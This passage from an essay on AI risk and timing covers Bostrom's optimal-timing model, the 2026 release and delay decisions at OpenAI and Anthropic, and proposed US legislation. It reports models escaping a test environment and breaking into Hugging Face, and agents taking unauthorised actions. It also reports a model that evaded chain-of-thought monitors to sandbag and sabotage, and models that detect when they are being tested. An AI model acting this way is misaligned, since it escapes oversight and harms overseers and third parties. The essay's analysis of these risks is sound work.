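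This is a plausible account of how engineers learn, but the rates are assumptions. The most important assumption is that the rapid progress at the start does not depend on earlier preparation. If developers need five years of preparation to test a superintelligence properly, those who skip it lose more than the model accounts for. The model also places all the risk of an AI catastrophe on launch day, which excludes the possibility that a finished system escapes from the laboratory before then and kills everyone. Bostrom admits that in practice there may be a series of gradual releases instead of a single launch.

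Bostrom considers dangers from other systems during the pause, such as new biological weapons designed with AI. If these dangers doubled the death rate, the best pause would usually be shorter. He also adds safety tests, which more dangerous systems fail more often. Developers who start with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between can then launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

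It may be hard for anyone to pause for as long as is optimal in the model. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on safety work, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months. That might be enough for the four-month pause in the first row of the table, but the 1.3-year pause for a system whose risk is 20% or 50% would require rivals or governments to cooperate.

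Bostrom worries about government pauses as well. A ban might come too early, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when the pause ended. One commenter replied that most of these outcomes describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would stop progress in computing too. That is a fair point, but people choosing a policy also have to consider how likely it is to fail.

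### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout, so if everyone dies, he doesn't count the loss of the generations that would have followed. An impersonal view would also count people who may never be born, but he leaves that analysis for later. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he might never write it and that other important factors also affect which date would be best overall. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and aliens.

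The person-affecting view is attractive because delay harms particular people, such as a woman whose cancer treatment comes too late. But the view implies that it would be no great tragedy if everyone alive became infertile and lived happily to old age as the last generation. One commenter thought nearly any politician would call this a catastrophe, and compared the paper to advice for somebody who doesn't mind killing others to live longer. That comparison is unfair, because the view counts everyone alive equally and is not selfish, but it is still a narrow basis for a decision that could end human history.

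Bostrom answered that he does not claim the view is correct. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complicated morality and that it is useful to work out its consequences separately. He added that governments spend much more on living citizens than on distant generations, and that he had taken the impersonal view in earlier papers. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all whether any will exist.

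A small concern for future generations changes the results. A commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. These people could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

An impersonal view can justify a far longer wait. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger from AI against other dangers that could destroy humanity during the wait. As Bostrom summarises the rule, people should wait until another year's delay would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk that year adds from other dangers. If those other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI is again 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is best to wait about 29 years, until the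 risk from AI is just under 1%. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more.

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected to the model even as an account of what living people want, because they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a count of years leaves most of this out. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said that the wish for the world to continue belonged in the analysis he had postponed. This reply is weak because a living person's wish is an interest of someone who already exists.

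### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter concluded that the 97% rule would then permit killing 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous, but the commenter thought a 97% chance of killing everyone was even worse for anybody who cares about the future, because the 3% left after the random killing could rebuild.

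Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant that a 97% risk was acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match. The lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, whereas a failed launch would affect everyone alike.

The first reply is right about the 97%, but the commenter pointed out that the same problem arises in the later models. In those models, a launch at a 21% risk is worth making, and its value is about the same as that of killing a fifth of humanity to give the rest very long lives. The appeal to unequal outcomes is better, and it resembles Keeney and Winkler's idea that who dies matters as well as how many. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less convincing, because someone who launches a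 system that he believes has a 21% chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

### Longer lives by other means

Bostrom's argument is strongest if superintelligence is the only way to avoid dying of old age. Another commenter complained that he modelled AI safety progress in great detail but never estimated the chance that medicine would extend lives without superintelligence. He does calculate that, in the five-year scenario, if medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause for a system with a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

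The missing probability matters because it lowers the limit on acceptable risk. If people now alive have a 10% chance of reaching the same 1,400 years through ordinary medicine, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400, or 176 years, and the limit falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the limit is 49%. Bostrom answered that progress against ageing had been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause late rather than early, but gave no numbers.

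The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A forum post, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), lists this among the model's biggest weaknesses, citing a permanent victory for one's political enemies as an example of something worse. Other commenters feared that a few people would control the superintelligence and use it to enslave everyone else. Such outcomes would have a negative value, below the zero Bostrom assigns to death, so even a modest chance of them would lower every limit he derives. He does not estimate how likely they are.

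### Häggström and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, finds the argument for speed abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects to leaving out future generations and to treating people as if they cared about little except their own well-being. He guesses that the average person would accept less than a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom himself says few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

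Häggström also accuses Bostrom of protecting himself from criticism by defending a reckless policy in a way that lets him say, when challenged, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but he also sums it up as advice to move quickly towards superintelligence, which readers are likely to remember. Häggström is less fair when he presents the paper simply as a case for rushing ahead, since Bostrom finds that a pause before the launch is often worthwhile.

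Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit similarly objected that a patient decides for himself whether to have surgery, while in Bostrom's model a planner could decide for him. Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it, and that the patient would presumably have the final say.

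This is a complete answer for a real patient, but there would be only one launch, and a healthy child would face the same risk as a dying man who had asked for it. Even Häggström's majority would impose the risk on billions of people who had voted against it. D'Alembert's objection to forced inoculation therefore applies even to a launch that raises everyone's life expectancy.

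## Release and delay decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Bostrom's model has a single launch day, but the companies that build frontier AI decide every few months whether to train or release a somewhat stronger system. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released a model that it had given its highest rating for cyber risk, while Anthropic put off training its next model and paused the general release of new ones.

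### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model called Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same rating.

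The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy that sets a model's precautions according to its risks. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

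So the rating describes what a model can do, not how likely it is to hurt anyone. OpenAI may still release a Critical model once it judges that the stronger safeguards it requires "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In *Path to Astra* and its launch-day *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI gave no probability of catastrophe and no figure for how small the risk must be for release. Nobody outside the company can therefore compare its judgment with the limits that Jones and Bostrom calculated.

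The rating is also not a measure of extinction risk. A cyberattack could do enormous damage, but it is hard to see how one could kill everybody by itself. Biological weapons and AI that improves itself are more plausible routes to extinction, and OpenAI rated Astra lower in both areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology and chemistry, the level at which it might meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI adds that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or longer runs might bring out more.

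### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without permission. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added programs that look for abuse, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

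That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real danger is smaller, because somebody who gets past the model's refusals still faces the other safeguards, and OpenAI can apply stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

OpenAI relied on better training and on monitoring to guard against unauthorised action. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of completing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But zero failures do not prove that the risk is zero, and neither did d'Alembert's list of 1,200 patients without a death. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card to say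 the same about its own results. It also warned that models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

Astra is, however, harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that it had asked the model to cheat in most of these cases, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in tests, but because it was harder to monitor, OpenAI had to rely more on those tests.

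The main benefit OpenAI cited in *Path to Astra* was help for defenders, who can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that OpenAI also claimed record results at launch on tests of computer use, coding, science and professional work. Both claims are about what the model can do. OpenAI did not estimate how much good the release would do, or what people would lose if it waited another month.

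### The AI Security Institute's result

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was well defended and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

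Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore shows roughly what someone who stole a model or got past all its safeguards could do to a company that was not watching its network, but not how often such thefts or bypasses will happen.

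The institute concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models, which was useful because the earlier evidence was mixed. OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into hardened software, but Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The institute's report came three months after the first release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April. At that pace, defenders who expect several years to prepare for each new level of ability will be too late.

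### Anthropic's two delays

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

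Amodei wanted the extra weeks before training mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work, found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and set up restricted computing clusters, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was not good enough.

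Doing some of this work before pretraining starts can prevent problems that a company might otherwise have to repair later. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its pretraining data. Better security is also most useful if it is in place before there is a model to steal.

The delay was a choice, not simply the result of a rule. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, Anthropic once promised to halt work on new models if they outran its safety measures. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the policy's third version weakened this promise. But Anthropic had held models back before. It paused some riskier training for several weeks after its own agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Constantin's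 *I take responsibility* (2026) reports Amodei's statement in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months.

In September, Amodei had explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) why he wanted to slow down. He thought AI was improving drastically faster because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the danger.

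In November, however, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. In September he had written that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People in eighteenth-century France also died because of waiting too long for a safer method.

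### Whether the risk is fixed

Amodei objects to weighing AI's benefits against its risks as if building AI meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI and can be very small if they make the right choices.

He is right that the risk is not fixed. Inoculation became much safer when the Suttons made shallower cuts, though the colliders' critics never had anything comparable to adjust. But a company that has chosen its safeguards and is about to start training still has to decide whether the remaining chance of disaster is low enough. If more work can lower the risk, the company also needs to know by how much to judge whether six weeks is too long or far too short.

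Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough for stronger ones. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, similarly objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.

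### Six weeks as a sum

The cost of a delay can be estimated from the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom uses. Suppose that each day's delay means one more day of deaths that AI would have prevented. Then six weeks cost

42 × 170,000 ≈ 7.1 million lives.

That is about 0.09% of the 8.2 billion people alive. A six-week delay would therefore be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.91%.

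But delaying one training run by six weeks probably delays AI progress by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers continue to work on everything else with the models they already have. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. If the benefits of AI also arrive two to three days later, the number of lives lost falls to between 340,000 and 510,000, and a cut in extinction risk of 0.004 to 0.006 percentage points would offset that loss.

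Anthropic's other new measure may slow progress more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

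| Delay in the arrival of AI's benefits | Lives lost, if AI would prevent all deaths | Cut in extinction risk that repays it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 days | 340,000 to 510,000 | 0.004 to 0.006 points |
| 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| 6 weeks | 7.1 million | 0.09 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 points |

The calculation becomes difficult in the last two rows. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could easily support a six-week delay, but by this calculation could not justify a ten-year delay even if it removed all of the risk.

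The figures assume that AI will eventually prevent every death, and that a delay now postpones this by the same number of days. If the whole delay carries through, holding back Mythos for four months would lead to 21 million deaths by this calculation, though nobody thinks it did. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, the deaths from a six-week delay fall to about 71,000, and a cut in extinction risk of 1 in 115,000 would offset them. People who doubt that AI will cure ageing should therefore expect a delay to cause fewer deaths than the table suggests.

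The calculation also treats every death as equally bad. If medicine gave the people who die during the delay only ten more years each, while extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify the delay would fall from 0.09 percentage points to about 0.02. The calculation also leaves out future people. If it included the 10¹⁷ future lives that Kent estimated, a cut of less than 1 in 10 billion would be enough. Someone who takes the person-affecting view would reject that last figure but could accept the others.

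### What the delay might achieve

Sceptics about AI risk have the best reason to dispute that the delay is worthwhile. The superforecasters who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% would have to believe that a six-week delay could remove nearly three-quarters of that risk to justify it. If the real delay is two to three days, it would need to remove only 3% to 5% of the risk, but it still isn't obvious that one company could do that.

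For people who think the risk is larger, the result depends on how fast safety work reduces it. Houlden's version of Jones's model assumed a reduction of about a tenth a year, at which rate a six-week delay would remove about 1.2% of the risk. That would outweigh the loss of 7.1 million lives only if the risk is above about 7%, so the median AI researcher might well oppose the delay.

If the six-week delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, safety researchers everywhere gain only three days before they arrive. Setting six weeks of safety research against three days' worth of deaths would therefore overstate the value of the delay. At the same rate of progress, the break-even risk is 7% again. The delay does better than this only if Anthropic gets more from it than three ordinary days of safety research. Anthropic probably does, since it moved more than 100 people and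 fixed thousands of security problems. Most of the benefit then comes from how Anthropic used the six weeks, and very little from dangerous capabilities arriving later.

Competition could matter more than any of this. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposed that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first, and 60% if anybody else does. On those figures, a delay that lowered Anthropic's chance of being first by one percentage point would raise the total risk by 0.2 points, more than twice the possible reduction in risk from waiting six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

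The commenter's figures were only an illustration, and every company can make the same argument about its rivals. Amodei hopes for the opposite effect. He thinks a company that visibly gives something up for safety puts pressure on others to match it, through the people they want to hire and sometimes through customers. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade, because Anthropic draws others into the race and the standard of safety it sets is still far too low.

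Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had really given anything up, since it might have recently finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell, but independent evaluators such as METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, may be able to check because Anthropic has given them roughly the same access as its employees.

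Häggström, who had criticized Bostrom for ignoring consent, thinks the sacrifice is trivial either way. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. The comparison assumes that the canyon is close and that stopping would do little harm. Amodei would dispute both assumptions, but if Häggström is right about the first, even hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths from stopping would not be a good reason to continue.

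### Benefits people have now

The harm from a delay depends on what people lose while they wait. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that Anthropic's existing models remain available during its delay. People who use Claude today therefore lose only the extra benefit of the next model, and there is no good measure of that benefit.

In medicine, the most impressive evidence comes from simulated patients. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which the company's diagnostic system and general physicians asked questions and ordered tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A similar improvement with real patients would save many lives. But hospitals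 would first need trials, approval and changes in how doctors work, and releasing a stronger model six weeks earlier would not speed these up much.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, a model that produces even more ideas will not speed up cures proportionally. Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases in five to ten years therefore also depends on faster laboratory testing.

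The newest models have clearly made a difference in mathematics, which needs no laboratories. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The most in any previous year was four. Such proofs may eventually help people in ways no one can foresee, but people don't die because a theorem is proved six weeks later, as they do when a medicine is delayed that long.

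Some of the most practical benefits of AI come from specialized models rather than general frontier models. One example is Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which neither of Anthropic's delays affects. The news agency AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives an extra day to get people out of danger.

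Much of the gain from a model's work can be lost before it reaches the people it is meant to benefit. He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman called the signs of higher productivity across the economy "debatable and not large".

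These studies are all retrospective, and models are improving quickly. In November 2026 METR reported that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six weeks behind can handle tasks only about three-quarters as long. That is a real loss for a programmer, but it is very weak evidence that people will die because of the delay.

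Helping defenders, the benefit OpenAI stressed, may depend more on having the newest model. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. Such proofs used to take experts years. Defenders also need to find flaws before attackers with equally good models do, so a few weeks can matter. This is a reason to give defenders early access, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's most advanced abilities, but it doesn't require releasing those abilities to everyone.

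### Repeated releases and the doubts of staff

Even if releasing Astra was a good decision, releasing the next model may not be. Each release adds its own risk, and small risks accumulate, as they did over Bernoulli's fourteen inoculations. If every frontier release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, five companies that each released six models a year would together create a risk of about 3% a year. Six releases a year from one company is plausible, since OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. The risk is also unlikely to stay the same from one model to the next. Fourteen inoculated patients all undergo the same operation, but each new AI model is more capable than the one before it, so the safety of one model is only limited evidence that the next will be safe.

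In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

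On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

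Employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not, so their doubts deserve weight, though people who choose to work on safety may be more worried than most, as with the guests at the February summit. Their doubts also bear on whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which staff were debating and neither company's announcement resolves. Keeping a model internal would prevent outside users from misusing it, but someone could still steal it, or it could escape as the ones in July did. The company could also use it to build a stronger successor. The public would bear much of the risk but get few of the benefits.

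## Bills that would move the decision from companies to government

As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress have introduced several bills that would stop AI companies from deciding alone whether to release a dangerous model. None has passed, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

Companies know their models better than officials do, which is a good reason to make them hand over evidence but gives them no special right to choose how much risk other people should bear. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff (2026) argued that Congress had already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

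### Who would decide, and by what test

| Proposal | Who would decide | Test |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Outside organisations check developers, and the Commerce Department can block a model | Whether the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce Department regulator, relying on outside checks | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary | Safety standards set by the government |
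| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in advance | Whether a system is superintelligent or has certain "precursor" traits |

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, it covers developers' safety frameworks, new-model reports and incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a company used only internally. This version, which is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), would also stop states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, but that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

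*GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms defined in an earlier draft of the bill. Mitigation is what a developer does about a risk, so the term does not set the limit Compton was looking for on how much risk may remain. A company could take every known precaution and still leave a 5% chance of catastrophe.

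Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under a licensing system, an unapproved model stays off the market, whereas under a power to block, the model is released unless the regulator stops it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an even weaker proposal, under which the government must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and developers may go ahead if the evaluators miss a deadline. The strength of such a rule depends on the agency's staffing.

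Licensing has the opposite weakness, since an overstretched agency would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. Officials might also wait too long, because the public would blame them for a disaster caused by a model they had approved but would hardly notice the people who died during a delay. The father in d'Alembert's inoculation example likewise faced reproach for acting or for waiting. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

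The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three regulatory bills with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before they released them. The Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

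They also identify the draft's biggest problem: most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of task AI can complete would double five times in those 18 months, to 32 times its current length.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. *Reason* magazine reported in November that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban would avoid having to judge each model separately, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covers. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

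The AI company Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now.

### Whether benefits count

Words such as "dangerous" leave the regulator to choose how likely a disaster has to be, and make it unclear whether a model's benefits can count in its favour. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Benefits are irrelevant under that wording, because being able to cure cancer would not make a model less dangerous. But a Commerce Secretary deciding whether an ordinary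 release is unacceptably dangerous would find it hard to ignore such a benefit.

Some other proposals use legal standards that lend themselves to weighing a model's risks against its benefits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. American courts often judge what is reasonable by weighing the burden of precautions. In a 1947 ruling, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people must take a precaution if its burden is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. This is an expected-value calculation, and the burden of withholding a model includes losing its benefits. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, according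 to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Courts might well interpret that duty in a similar way.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability leaves the decision to the company but makes it count other people's losses, up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But if the company has only $1 trillion to lose, its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it still expects to profit by going ahead. Nobody could sue after an extinction. Liability is therefore useful against smaller accidents, but for the largest ones a government needs a way to stop the release beforehand.

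### Limits in Europe and in nuclear power

The European Union's rules let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could accept very different chances of disaster and both comply. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to define tiers of risk, mainly according to what a model can do, and to explain why a model below a given tier is acceptable. The risks include loss of control over a model and help with making biological weapons. Signatories must allow a safety margin and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by their own criteria. Signing is voluntary, though the AI Act imposes legal duties on developers whether they sign or not. The Code improves on a purely internal policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because it requires companies to justify their criteria to a regulator.

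Nuclear regulators have been more willing to name a number. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal for people living near a power plant. Their risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than a tenth of one per cent of the risk of accidental death that Americans ran anyway. That background risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal comes to

0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005,

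or 1 in 2 million a year. The Commission set a similar goal for deaths from cancer.

Its two reasons were that a nuclear plant's neighbours should bear no significant extra risk, and that the danger to society should be no greater than from other practical ways of generating electricity. The first has the same fault that Kent found in comparisons between colliders and asteroids, since other dangers do not show that a new one is worth accepting. The second is better because it compares nuclear power with what people would use instead.

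AI would fail this standard even on the sceptics' figures. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 1 in 64,000 a year, which would be some thirty times the nuclear goal if the catastrophe killed everyone. A regulator would also have to apply the limit to the whole industry, because thirty frontier releases a year that each just met the goal would together carry a risk of about 1 in 67,000 a year.

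But the nuclear number may not be right for AI. A 1 in 2 million risk to 8.2 billion people means about 4,100 expected deaths, roughly the number that occur worldwide in 35 minutes. If AI would prevent all deaths, as in the most optimistic calculation about Anthropic's delay, then delaying it by an hour to avoid that risk would cause more deaths than it prevented, counting only people now alive. Other power stations can replace a nuclear plant, but there may be no equally quick substitute for an AI that cures diseases.

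### Each person's interest beforehand

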